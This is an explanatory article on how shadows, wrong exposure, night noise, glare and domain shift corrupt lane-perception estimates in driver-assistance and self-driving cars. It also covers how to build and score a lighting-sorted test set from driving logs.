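# Robustness of learned lane-perception networks to shadows and poor lighting in self-driving cars

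## What a lane-perception network estimates and how a car steers by it

A lane-perception network is a neural network that takes images from a car's camera and estimates the position of the lane relative to the car. Many cars with driver assistance and some self-driving cars use this estimate to steer. The most common use is lane centring, in which the driver-assistance system steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The network is robust to lighting if its estimates stay accurate when, for example, trees cast shadows across the markings or the headlamps are the only light. The car acts on each estimate immediately, so a large enough error can take it out of the lane.

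In each cycle, the camera takes a frame, and the network uses it to estimate the car's lateral offset and heading error. A controller converts these estimates into a steering command, a motor turns the wheels, and the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place. A 2015 research system, described later, ran at 10 cycles a second, which its designers considered enough below 80 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 2.2 metres between commands. A 2020 design from Milan aimed for 100 cycles a second, and its network needed only 5 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer.

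### Lateral offset and heading error

The lateral offset is the distance in metres from the car's centre of mass to the nearest point on the lane's centreline, with a plus or minus sign for the side. The heading error is the angle between the direction in which the car points and the tangent to the centreline at that nearest point. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (Cudrano, Mentasti and colleagues, 2020), which describes the Milan design, uses these definitions. It also lists a third input that a steering controller needs, the shape of the centreline ahead, without which the car would begin every bend late.

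A car in the middle of its lane can still drift out of it if its heading is slightly off. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a heading error of 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, moves the car sideways by half a metre every second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so on a straight road it would touch the line in 1.7 seconds.

### From pixels to metres

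A camera image shows the road in perspective, so ten pixels near the horizon cover far more road than ten pixels near the bonnet. On a flat road the conversion to metres needs only the camera's height h above the road and its focal length f, expressed in pixels. Suppose the camera looks level along the road. A point on the road at distance Z lies h below the camera, so the ray of light from it drops h metres over Z metres. Inside the camera the same ray spans y pixels over f pixels, where y is the point's distance below the horizon in the image. The two triangles have the same shape, so y/f = h/Z, which gives

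Z = f·h / y

The same reasoning sideways gives x/f = X/Z for a point x pixels to the side of the image centre. Putting in the expression for Z, the focal length cancels:

X = x·h / y

For example, a camera might be mounted 1.2 metres above the road, on the car's midline, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. On the image row 120 pixels below the horizon, which is 10 metres ahead, the left lane line appears 225 pixels left of centre and the right line 125 pixels right of centre. The formula places them 2.25 metres to the left and 1.25 metres to the right, so the middle of the lane is 0.50 metres to the left. On the row 40 pixels below the horizon, which is 30 metres ahead, the lines appear 88 pixels left and 28 pixels right of centre, so the middle of the lane is 0.90 metres to the left.

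A straight line through these two midpoints has the form X = a + b·Z, with a = −0.30 and b = −0.02. The intercept a is the sideways position of the centreline where it passes the car, so the car is 0.30 metres to the right of the centre. The slope b is the direction of the lane as the car sees it: the lane runs off to the left by 1.1 degrees, which means that the car points 1.1 degrees to the right of it. Counting rightward as positive, the heading error is −arctan(b) and the lateral offset is −a·cos(arctan(b)), which for such small angles is just −a. (Strictly this is the offset at the camera. Moving the reference point back to the centre of mass changes it by a few centimetres.)

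Real cameras tilt and sit off-centre. *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure, inverse perspective mapping, which uses a 3×3 matrix computed from the camera's calibration to map image points to road points. The matrix corrects for the tilt but assumes flat ground. On a slope, lines that are parallel on the road seem to converge or spread apart, and the same happens when braking makes the car's nose dip. The distortion is nearly symmetrical, so it mostly cancels at the midpoint when both lane lines are in view, but it does not cancel when only one is. By the formulas above, with a camera 1.2 metres up and a single line 1.75 metres to the side, one degree of unnoticed pitch produces an apparent heading error of about 1.5 degrees.

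Roads also bend, so practical systems fit curves. Cudrano and colleagues describe each line's direction as a cubic function of the distance along it, then solve for the point on the centreline directly beside the car. The camera cannot see the road under the car, so they keep earlier detections within 5 to 10 metres and use wheel sensors to shift them backwards as the car advances. Their filter also estimates the lane's width, which lets the system compensate briefly for a lost line. On four drives around two racetracks, the mean error was 0.45 to 0.95 metres in lateral offset and 1.6 to 3.9 degrees in heading. The offset errors were small relative to the tracks, which were 9 to 12 metres wide, but in a 3.5-metre lane an error of 0.45 metres would use up half the spare room on one side.

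### Networks that output numbers and networks that output lines

A direct estimator outputs lateral offset and heading error as numbers, without drawing lane lines. The approach goes back to *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015). Earlier systems either parsed the whole scene into objects or mapped the image straight to a steering angle, and *DeepDriving* proposed a middle course. Its network outputs 13 numbers, called affordance indicators. One is the angle between the car and the road. Seven apply while the car is inside a lane. They are the distances to four lane markings (the two edges of its own lane and the far edges of the neighbouring ones) and to the car ahead in each of three lanes. The other five apply when the car straddles a marking. Lateral offset is half the difference between the distances to the left and right edges of the lane.

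Chen and colleagues trained the network on 484,815 images from 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, an open-source racing game also used as a research simulator, which provides the exact values for every frame. On tracks not used in training, the network's mean error was about 0.16 metres for the edges of the car's own lane and 0.033 radians (1.9 degrees) for the angle. It drove in the game without a collision. On smartphone video from real roads, it identified the correct lane and detected lane changes, but this evidence is weaker because there were no measured positions to check its distances against.

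Lane-line detectors output the lane lines themselves, and geometry like that above does the rest. He and colleagues sort them by how the network represents a line, which gives five forms:

- Pixel segmentation produces a mask the size of the image that marks which pixels belong to a lane line. To tell one line from the next, the network either has a separate class for each line, up to a fixed maximum, or leaves a clustering step to group the pixels. Software then picks the strongest pixel at regular heights and fits a curve through them.
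- Keypoint networks output separate points along the lines. They usually add something that helps to group the points, such as the displacement from each point to the start of its line.
- Anchor-based networks start from a set of candidate lines across the image. For each candidate the network outputs a score for whether a real line lies nearby, how far up the image that line extends, and the sideways shift at evenly spaced heights that turns the candidate into the detected line.
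- Row-wise classification lays a coarse grid over the image and outputs, for each lane line and each row, the probability that the line passes through each cell. The average of the cell positions, weighted by probability, gives one point per row. A nearly horizontal line crosses many cells of one row, so some later networks can classify by column instead.
- Parametric-curve networks output the few numbers that define a whole line. These may be the coefficients of a cubic, x = ay³ + by² + cy + d in image coordinates, or the four control points of a Bézier curve.

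Lane detectors differ in the form of their output and in how well they work in bad light, but the lines they detect all have to be converted into an offset. Lee and Liu (2021) used a very simple method in *End-to-End Deep Learning of Lane Detection and Path Prediction*. They took a band nine pixel rows high from a segmentation mask, averaged the positions of the lane pixels separately in its left and right halves, and used the midpoint of the two averages as the lane centre. Because the band lies some way ahead of the car, the offset tended to be too large, so they multiplied it by 0.6. For the path ahead, they clustered the line pixels, projected them to a top-down view and fitted parallel quadratic curves.

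Lee and Liu then compared two segmentation networks while a simulated car drove in TORCS traffic. The smaller network had a lower mean offset error (0.10 metres against 0.11), but it produced an offset in only 82% of frames, against 94% for the larger one. Shadows and other cars hid the markings in the rest. Lee and Liu attributed the smaller network's lower average error to the missing frames, which would have been the hard ones. Unlike a lane-line detector, a direct estimator returns a heading for every frame, accurate or not, so its average error includes the frames that a detector may skip.

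### The lane-centring loop

Perception is one of three parts of the loop, with the controller and the actuation. Write e for the lateral offset, ψ for the heading error, v for speed, κ for the curvature of the car's path (one divided by the radius of its turn) and κ_road for the curvature of the lane. As long as the offset is small compared with the radius of the bend,

de/dt = v·sin ψ
dψ/dt = v·(κ − κ_road)

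The steering wheel sets κ, which changes the heading, which in turn changes the offset. A controller that looked only at the offset would therefore overshoot: at the moment the car reached the centre it would be pointing across the lane at its steepest angle. This is why the controller needs both estimates. The one in *DeepDriving* is a single line:

steering command = C·(angle − distance to lane centre / road width)

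Here C is a constant that the designers tune to the driving conditions. The steering command is zero when the car is off-centre but already points back towards the centre at an angle proportional to its offset.

Chen and colleagues found that scattered wrong estimates did little harm, because the following cycles corrected the car's position. But the controller steers to bring the estimated offset to zero, so if the estimate is wrong by 0.3 metres for long enough, the car settles 0.3 metres from the centre. A steady heading error also shifts the car. Under the formula above, the shift on a straight road equals the error in radians times the road width, so an error of 0.02 radians on a road 10 metres wide shifts the car by 0.2 metres. A disturbance that lasts several seconds, as a long shadow can, is therefore more dangerous than one bad frame.

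Actuation turns the command into wheel movement. The kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one, gives the front-wheel angle for a desired curvature κ as arctan(L·κ), where L is the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.7 metres in a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the angle is 0.3 degrees, so motorway steering consists of very small corrections. The company comma makes openpilot, open-source software that adds driver assistance to cars people already own. Its release notes *openpilot 0.11* (2026) distinguish between cars that accept a steering angle and cars that accept a torque. The delay between command and response also varies from car to car, and the software has used a live estimate of it since *openpilot 0.10* (2025).

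### Lane lines or a predicted path in current systems

Many recent systems are end-to-end, meaning that a network goes from the image to a driving plan without computing a lateral offset. The plan is either a series of future positions (waypoints) or the steering and speed commands themselves. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End* (2026) shows that the two are closely related by converting commands into waypoints with vehicle models such as the bicycle model. According to *Navigation Integrated End-To-End Path Planning Development and Vehicle Testing* (2026), most existing end-to-end models output a short-horizon path.

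openpilot has moved from one approach to the other. comma's founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that an early network trained to copy human steering angles drove for perhaps 10 seconds before its errors added up and the car drifted to one side. The first openpilot corrected it with a second network that located the left and right lane lines, subtracting a multiple of their average position from the steering angle. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, dates the change: in March 2021 comma offered, as an option, a model that could steer without instructions to stay between the lines, and in July 2022 it became the default. Version 0.10 then removed the separate planning program that had turned the predicted human path into one the car could follow.

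In openpilot 0.11, from March 2026, a vision network still predicts lane lines, but the software uses them only for display. A small second network takes in the last two seconds of driving and outputs the action, which kvynlim identifies in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* as a desired curvature and acceleration. On its website, *make driving chill*, comma says that more than 30,000 cars have its devices and lists version 0.11.2, from October 2026, as the latest release.

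Other developers also predict paths. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters that generates trajectories, for developing autonomous vehicles. *Helm.ai Introduces Helm.ai Driver, Vision-Only Real-Time Path Prediction Neural Network* describes a camera-only path predictor, though the supplier demonstrated it in simulation.

Some developers still build networks that perceive lanes explicitly. Autoware's *Latest News / December ‘25 /CES Community Demo #2* (2025) presents Ego Lanes, an open-source network that uses one front camera and is meant for lane departure warning, lane keeping and hands-free driving. Autoware's driver-assistance software, *Vision Pilot*, is intended for series-production cars. These sources don't establish which approach Tesla, General Motors, Ford or Toyota use in their factory-fitted lane centring.

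How a system steers determines what a robustness test can measure. If the system steers by lane lines or by a direct estimate, the test can compare its offset and heading with the true values in each frame. If the system predicts a path, an error caused by bad light appears only in the predicted path or curvature. Lane lines that look right on an openpilot screen are poor evidence that the steering is right, because the steering does not use them.

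## How shadows and low light corrupt the estimate

Shadows on the road create edges that resemble painted lane markings. The camera's exposure may suit the sky or a tunnel instead of the road, and dim light makes the image noisy. The network may then handle the image badly because its training images looked different. These causes produce different errors in the offset and the heading, so the pattern of errors in a driving log often points to the cause. Human drivers have related trouble. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that national crash databases in the United States and the United Kingdom list shadows and dazzling reflections among the factors that contribute to crashes.

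### False edges from shadows

The brightness of a patch of road is the light falling on it multiplied by the share that it reflects. As an illustration, suppose that asphalt reflects 10% of the light and paint 40%, and that 80,000 lux fall on the road in direct sun but only 10,000 in shade (lux is the unit for light falling on a surface). The reflected light, also in lux, is then:

| | Asphalt | Paint |
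|---|---|---|
| In sun | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| In shade | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Shaded paint is half as bright as sunlit asphalt. A fixed brightness threshold that separates paint from asphalt in the sun therefore rejects all the shaded paint, and one low enough to accept shaded paint also accepts sunlit asphalt. Comparing neighbouring pixels works better, because in either light paint is four times as bright as the asphalt beside it. But brightness changes by a factor of eight where the edge of a shadow crosses bare asphalt, so the strongest edge in the image may not be a lane marking.

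Shadows were also a familiar problem for older lane detectors, which searched for edges with hand-written rules. *Using DP Towards A Shortest Path Problem-Related Application* (2019) describes one with an average precision of 97.5% on 1,573 frames. It still failed on some tree and vehicle shadows because it could not remove their edges cleanly.

A neural network can use more than single edges. A painted line has two, typically 10 to 15 centimetres apart with a brighter surface between them, whereas the shadow of a building has only one. Narrow shadows and narrow gaps of sunlight are the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues describe how fences and streetlights cast long dark stripes when the sun is low, and how sunlight passing through a railing leaves bright stripes on the road that match paint in shape and colour. They add that overhead wires can produce false lines of both kinds. In their simulated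 tests, shadows reduced point accuracy more than any other disturbance.

A railing that runs parallel to the road casts a shadow parallel to the road, wherever the sun is. If the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon and at right angles to the road, the top edge of a 0.75-metre guard rail casts its shadow 4.3 metres to the side. The shadow's edge can then form a straight line inside the nearest lane for as long as the rail continues. A lamp post's shadow follows the lane only when the sun is roughly in line with the road. With the sun at the same height, a 10-metre post casts a shadow 57 metres long, which a car at 90 km/h takes 2.3 seconds to pass.

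The effect on steering depends on where the false line lies. Suppose a car is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and the detector labels a shadow 0.8 metres inside the left line as the line. The midpoint between the two detected lines moves 0.4 metres to the right, and the controller steers the car there, using up almost half of the 0.85 metres it had to spare. If the shadow also lies at an angle of 3 degrees to the lane, the estimated lane direction turns by half of that, or 1.5 degrees. This heading error is larger than the one in the earlier example, which moved a car sideways by half a metre every second.

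*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) reports that deliberately cast shadows made three detectors output sunlit strips as lane lines and caused a test car in a controlled area to leave its lane. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the shadows to cause errors. It shows that light alone can make a car leave its lane, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary shadows do so.

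### Exposure set for the wrong part of the scene

A camera adjusts its exposure through shutter time and gain (electronic amplification). Standard auto-exposure picks one setting for the whole frame, so it cannot correct sunlit and shaded areas separately. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) describes this limitation for in-car cameras that measure a person's pulse from their face.

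Tunnels and wide bridges are the extreme case. To continue the example, suppose that the lamps in a tunnel provide 100 lux, so that asphalt reflects 10 lux and paint 40, and that the camera stores brightness in equal steps from 0 to 255. If the exposure puts sunlit paint at 255, paint inside the tunnel has a value of 0.3 and asphalt 0.1, and both round to zero. If the exposure instead puts the tunnel's paint at 255, the camera also records everything brighter than 40 lux as 255, including both the asphalt and the paint outside the tunnel. Either way, paint and asphalt have the same value in part of the image, and no later processing of that frame can recover the line between them.

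Cameras made for cars usually record a wider range than this, so they lose the line only at larger differences in brightness. But *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021) reports brightness changes of up to 120 decibels at tunnel mouths, which is a ratio of a million to one by the usual convention for image sensors.

Auto-exposure also reacts late because it works from frames the camera has already taken. *JOCA* (2025), a study of camera design and control for object detection, simulated abrupt changes between day and night. A controller that used only the previous frame's brightness often saturated the image when the scene turned bright. After a change to darkness, results were about the same as in constant darkness. This suggests that tunnel exits are a bigger problem than entrances for such a controller. If the exposure takes half a second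 to settle, a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time.

*Zeus* (2020) describes a self-driving car that a University of Toronto student team entered in a competition. As the car approached a 10-metre tunnel, it correctly detected green traffic lights on the other side. Once it was inside, the camera's auto-exposure adapted to the dark and over-exposed everything beyond the exit, and the car slowed down unnecessarily. It stayed near the middle of its lane, but it also had satellite and inertial positioning to fall back on, unlike a car that steers by camera alone.

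A milder form of the problem occurs on open roads. *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) found that standard auto-exposure made images too dark because the bright sky dominated the brightness measurement. The road then loses contrast even in daylight.

Wrong exposure mostly removes lane lines from the image, whereas shadows often add false ones. When lines are missing, a lane-line detector outputs fewer lines or none, and the steering software can respond, for instance by handing control back to the driver. A direct estimator still outputs an offset and a heading, even if the road in the image is uniformly white.

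### Noise in dim light

Light reaches the sensor as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) reproduces this effect in its simulated night images by making the noise variance proportional to local brightness. In very dim light the ratio falls faster than √N, because the sensor's electronics add noise that does not shrink with the signal.

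To find a lane line, the network needs the difference between paint and asphalt to stand out from the noise. Suppose that an asphalt pixel collects N photons and a pixel of fresh paint collects 4N, as in the example above. The difference is 3N and its noise is √(N + 4N), so

ratio = 3N / √(5N) ≈ 1.3·√N

With N = 2,500 the ratio is 67, and with a hundredth of the light it is still 6.7, which is enough to tell paint from asphalt. Worn paint that reflects only 15% of the light collects 1.5N photons. The ratio is then 0.5N/√(2.5N), or about 0.32·√N, which is 16 in the good light and 1.6 in the dim light. At 1.6, a single pixel is no longer enough to tell paint from asphalt reliably. A network can recover some of this loss by combining many pixels along the line, but a distant line is narrow in the image and covers fewer pixels. As the light dims, the network therefore tends to lose worn and distant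 markings first.

Raising the gain brightens the image but also amplifies the noise. *Unified Low-Light Traffic Image Enhancement via Multi-Stage Illumination Recovery* (2025) notes that noise is worse at high gain or with long shutter times, which makes lane boundaries harder to extract. A long shutter time collects more light but blurs the image. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) lists motion blur among the usual defects of night images, along with underexposure, noise and poor colour.

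Blur is less harmful to lane lines than to most other things on the road. With a shutter time of a fiftieth of a second, a car at 90 km/h moves half a metre during the exposure. On a straight road, points on a lane line move along the line in the image, so the blur lengthens the dashes and fades their ends but leaves the sides fairly sharp. In a bend or on a rough surface, the camera also turns or shakes, so the blur widens the line.

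Noise changes from frame to frame, so much of the error it causes scatters around the true value. For the camera in the earlier example, a one-pixel error at 30 metres is only 3 centimetres on the road. Chen and colleagues found that scattered errors of this kind did little harm to steering. A worn line that stays fainter than the noise for several seconds is more serious, because the error persists.

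### Headlights, glare and wet roads

The camera may capture lane lines far ahead by day, but at night the headlights light only the nearer part of the road, which harms the heading estimate more than the offset estimate. Suppose the network locates the lane centre at two distances, with an error of up to 5 centimetres at each, and a straight line through the two points gives the heading and the offset. If the points are 10 and 60 metres ahead and the errors are at their largest and have opposite signs, the slope is wrong by 0.10/50 = 0.002 radians, or 0.11 degrees. If the far point is only 20 metres ahead, the slope is wrong by 0.10/10 = 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees, which is five times as much. The offset comes from extending the line back to the car, and its error only about doubles, from 7 to 15 centimetres.

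The gap is narrower if the error is constant in pixels instead of centimetres, because distant points are then already less precise. In that case, the same loss of visible road roughly doubles the heading error and increases the offset error by two thirds.

A short view also makes bends harder to detect. In a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane departs from a straight line by 3.6 metres at a distance of 60 metres, but by only 0.4 metres at 20 metres. A network that sees only the first 20 metres therefore has little evidence of the curvature, which the controller needs to start turning on time.

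Glare can erase part of the image. *Unified Low-Light Traffic Image Enhancement via Multi-Stage Illumination Recovery* names extreme over-exposure from oncoming headlights as one of the main difficulties of night images. The headlights are likely to hide the lane line on the side of the oncoming traffic and leave the other one visible. As the previous section explained, errors from the pitch of the car mostly cancel when both lines are in view but not when only one is, so glare can disturb the estimated heading even when the remaining line is clear. According to Zhang and colleagues, sun glare affects white lines and dashed lines most.

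A film of water makes all of this worse, because it reflects light like a mirror. Much of the light from the car's headlights bounces forward, away from the camera, so the markings look dark. The road also reflects streetlights and other cars' headlights towards the camera. *VPGNet* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) reports that these reflections distort the appearance of markings, and that colours distort at night. Zhang and colleagues add that reflected streetlights can be white or yellow, the same colours as lane paint. A wet road at night can hide the real lines and produce false ones in the same frame.

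### Images unlike the training images

A network may estimate the lane badly even when a person can easily see it in the image. One reason is domain shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it receives in use. Darkness, a new camera, and a new country are all examples, and studies often change several of these at once.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-level Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection*, provide figures that help to separate them. They trained the same lane-line detector once on CULane, a large Chinese dataset that includes difficult scenes, and once on TuSimple, which consists mostly of images from US highways in good conditions. They then tested both versions on CULane and obtained these F1 scores, in percent:

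| Part of the CULane test set | Trained on CULane | Trained on TuSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Shadow | 74.2 | 16.8 |
| Night | 69.1 | 19.6 |
| Dazzling light | 65.6 | 25.4 |

In normal scenes, training on TuSimple instead of CULane lowered the score by 42 points, so cameras, roads and countries matter a great deal even in good light. Even the version trained on CULane, the same source as the test images, scored 18 points lower in shadow than in normal scenes, 23 lower at night and 26 lower in dazzling light.

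The two effects also reinforce each other. The version trained on CULane kept 75% of its normal score at night and 81% in shadow, while the version trained on TuSimple kept only 39% and 34%. These comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of lighting, because the night and shadow images also show different streets and traffic from the normal ones.

*PIG* (2024) offers weaker evidence that night is an unusually large shift. It compared samples of 1,000 images from several datasets used for scene parsing, the task of labelling every pixel of a street scene. On a two-dimensional plot, night scenes were further from real day scenes than video game scenes were, and they were more scattered. The plot is suggestive at most, because the plotting method, t-SNE, preserves close neighbours better than large distances.

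An earlier experiment shows how easily the causes become mixed. In *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition*, Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues (2022) adapted six standard image networks, from AlexNet to NASNet, to output seven points on each of the car's two lane lines. They trained the networks on 2,450 TuSimple images and tested them on 100 images per condition. Point accuracy was 85–92% by day, 40–52% at night and 23–39% on roads with occluded areas. On the occluded roads, the networks placed lane lines along the shadows of roadside objects or along defects in the pavement.

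The daytime images came from TuSimple, but all the others came from a GoPro camera on the bonnet of a car in Québec. The average fall of 40 percentage points from day to night therefore reflects a change of camera and country as well as light. The closest comparison within the Québec images is with daytime roads under light snow, where the networks scored 60–68%, on average 16 points higher than at night. They would probably have scored higher still on clear daytime roads filmed with the same camera, so darkness probably lowered the scores by between 16 and 40 points. With 100 images per condition and no control over which roads they show, the data do not support a more precise estimate.

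The ranking of the networks also changed, so daylight scores did not predict which networks would do well at night. NASNet was the best of the six by day, with 92%, but the worst both at night and on occluded roads. AlexNet was the worst by day but second at night.

Researchers can use a simulator to compare lighting conditions without changing the camera. Martinez, Sitawarin and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Grand Theft Auto V for Training, Testing and Enhancing Deep Learning*, trained a direct estimator on about 350,000 images from the video game. Like the *DeepDriving* network, it output an angle and the distances to lane markings and other cars. They found that errors tended to be larger at night. The training images covered all hours of the day evenly and lacked the noise of a real camera at night, so neither a shortage of night images nor sensor noise can explain the difference. That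 leaves the scene itself, in which less of the road is lit and the contrast is lower. But Martinez and colleagues gave no figures for the difference, and they mentioned it while discussing the distances to other cars, so it may not apply equally to lane position.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same frame, and a falling score is not enough to tell which ones are responsible. Each check below compares the error with something that only one cause would change.

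| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A detected line jumps sideways and then stays there for a second or more in sunshine | Shadow of a rail, fence, wire or post, or a strip of sunlight between shadows | Drive the same road at another time of day. A false line moves with the sun or disappears. |
| Lines vanish at a tunnel mouth or under a bridge and return shortly afterwards | Exposure set for the brighter or darker part of the scene | Count the road pixels at the lowest and highest possible values, and compare them with the logged shutter time and gain. |
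| The estimate jitters around a plausible value in the dark | Sensor noise | Record with the car parked. The scene is constant, so any remaining jitter comes from noise. |
| At night the offset is steady, but the heading wanders and the car turns late into bends | Short range of the headlights | Plot the heading error against the distance of the farthest detected lane point, then repeat with main beam on an empty road. |
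| One line disappears when another car approaches | Glare from headlights | Compare with frames from the same stretch without oncoming traffic. |
| Bright false lines appear only on wet roads | Reflections of lamps or the sun | Repeat the drive when the road is dry. |
| Scores are poor in every kind of light, including clear daylight | Domain shift from a new camera, country or type of road | Test on clear daytime images from the same camera before blaming the light. |
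| Scores are poor at night although the lines are sharp and well exposed | Too few night images in training | Count the night images in the training set, and test a version trained with more of them. |

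## Building a lighting test set from driving logs

Several of these checks compare a network's scores in different kinds of light, which requires labelled test images sorted by light. A team that records its own drives can build such a set by sorting the logs by light, labelling the lane lines, and keeping each drive entirely in either the training or the test data. The team can then score the network on each lighting subset separately.

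### Sorting the logs by light

The time of day is a poor guide by itself, because six in the evening is bright in June and dark in December. The sun's elevation above the horizon is better, and software can compute it from the time and GPS position in the log:

sin(elevation) = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator, which varies between −23.4 and +23.4 degrees over the year) and H is the hour angle, which grows by 15 degrees for every hour after solar noon. At 45 degrees north on an equinox, five hours after noon, the elevation is 10.5 degrees, which is low enough for the long shadows described in the previous section. A similar formula gives the sun's compass direction. If the sun is low and roughly ahead of the car, the frame is a candidate for the glare subset. After sunset, civil twilight lasts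 until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, nautical twilight until 12 and astronomical twilight until 18. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* describes a dataset with a single twilight class and a training set of 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images.

The sun's elevation doesn't show how bright a tunnel is or whether a street is lit. Image brightness is more useful, but auto-exposure hides much of the difference, so the sorting software should divide the brightness of the road pixels by shutter time and gain. Suppose the road has an average value of 90 in two frames, one taken at 1/1,000 second with a gain of 1 and the other at 1/50 second with a gain of 8. The two images look equally bright, but if the aperture is fixed and pixel values are proportional to light, the second road is 20 × 8 = 160 times darker. *Cyclops* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses three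 classes that suit this kind of sorting: bright, low light with artificial lamps, and near dark.

Shadows are harder to find automatically, because a frame with a fence's shadow across the lane can have the same average brightness as one without, so a person or a model has to examine the images themselves. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, to tag dashcam video from recent production cars for lighting, weather, lane visibility and other features. The logs also contain the cars' internal messages, including lane detection failures and moments when the lane-keeping assistance switched off, which help identify stretches to review. A team that relies on such tags should check a random sample by hand.

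It helps to give each image several tags (time of day, shadow on the road, glare, wet surface) instead of one category. In the VPGNet dataset from Lee and colleagues, for example, all night images are in one group regardless of weather, so a low score on that group could come from darkness or from wet roads.

### Labelling lines that are barely visible

If annotators label only clearly visible lines, they will leave out those hidden by bad light, and training will not penalize the network for missing them. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017), who introduced CULane in *Spatial As Deep*, therefore had lines labelled as smooth curves even where a car covered them or the paint had worn away, as long as the context showed where they ran. They noted that TuSimple and other earlier datasets left such lines out. CULane's labels cover at most four lines per image and exclude lanes on the far side of a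 barrier.

For a dark frame, the context may have to come from outside the image. Earlier and later frames of the same drive often show the missing piece of line. Daytime images of the same place can help too. The night labels in the dataset with the twilight class were improved by comparing each night image with its daytime counterpart. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may also help. The strength of the returning pulse shows how reflective a surface is, and Gao and colleagues note that this strength depends very little on the surrounding light.

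Software can also copy labels from a daytime drive or a map into a night image, but this requires a very precise position for the car. With the example camera from the first section (focal length 1,000 pixels), a sideways position error of 10 centimetres moves a copied label by 10 pixels at a distance of 10 metres. A 0.2-degree error in the car's direction adds 3.5 pixels at every distance. Together, these errors use up about two thirds of the 20 pixels that a common scoring rule allows. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025) warns about such errors in map-based labels and reports various wrong labels in LLAMAS, a set of about 100,000 motorway images labelled automatically from maps and lidar.

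Annotators should also record whether they could see each line or had to infer it. Pan and colleagues tested their network and measured F1 scores of 90.6% in normal scenes, 66.9% in shadow and 66.1% at night, but only 43.4% where the road had no visible lines. If a night subset contains more unpainted or worn roads than the daytime subset, the resulting drop in score will look like an effect of darkness. Scoring visible and inferred lines separately reveals this. The separate scores also matter for safety, because a detector that outputs nothing where no paint is visible may be behaving as its designers intended.

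### Splitting by drive

Two frames taken a second apart show nearly the same road, shadows and traffic. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memorisation. All frames from one drive should therefore be on the same side of the split. Keeping each stretch of road on one side is safer still, because a network can also memorise a street that the car passes every day. Gao and colleagues split their recordings by scene, with no geographic overlap between the sets. CULane splits its images by driver, with three drivers' recordings used for training and validation and another three drivers' recordings for testing.

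The split also matters for tuning. A lane-line detector assigns each line a confidence and discards lines below a threshold, and its F1 score is very sensitive to that threshold. A team that picks the threshold with the best score on the night test images has in effect trained on them, so it should choose the threshold on separate validation drives. It should also use the same threshold for every lighting subset, unless the finished car will change thresholds with the lighting.

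### Point accuracy and F1

Most published results use one of two scores. Point accuracy comes from the TuSimple benchmark, where the label of each line is a set of points at fixed heights in the image. The network's point at a given height is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the labelled one, measured sideways. Added up over all test images,

point accuracy = correct points / labelled points

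TuSimple also scores whole lines. An output line matches a labelled one if more than 85% of its points are correct. The false discovery rate is the share of output lines without a match.

Point accuracy does not penalize extra lines, so it is a poor measure of the false lines that shadows cause. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020) lists a fast detector with a point accuracy of 95.8%, although 19% of the lines it output were false. Another detector had a lower point accuracy, 95.2%, but only 12% of its lines were false.

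CULane's F1 score counts whole lines only. The scoring program draws each labelled line and each output line as a strip 30 pixels wide. It then divides the area where two strips overlap by the total area that they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union (IoU). An output line with an IoU above 0.5 is a true positive (TP). An output line without a match is a false positive (FP), and a labelled line without a match is a false negative (FN). Then

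precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / (TP + FN)
F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a night subset has 1,000 labelled lines, and the network outputs 800 lines, of which 650 match. Precision is 650/800 = 81%, recall is 650/1,000 = 65% and F1 is 72%. Precision and recall are worth reporting alongside F1, because false lines caused by shadows lower precision, while real lines missed in the dark lower recall.

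The two tolerances are more similar than they look. If two parallel strips are each 30 pixels wide and their centres are d pixels apart, measured at right angles to the strips, their IoU is (30 − d)/(30 + d), which is above 0.5 when d is below 10. In the first section's example, the left lane line slants about 60 degrees from the vertical in the image, so a perpendicular distance of 10 pixels is a horizontal distance of about 20 pixels, the same as TuSimple allows. Sato and Chen (2022) also call the two measures almost equivalent in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*.

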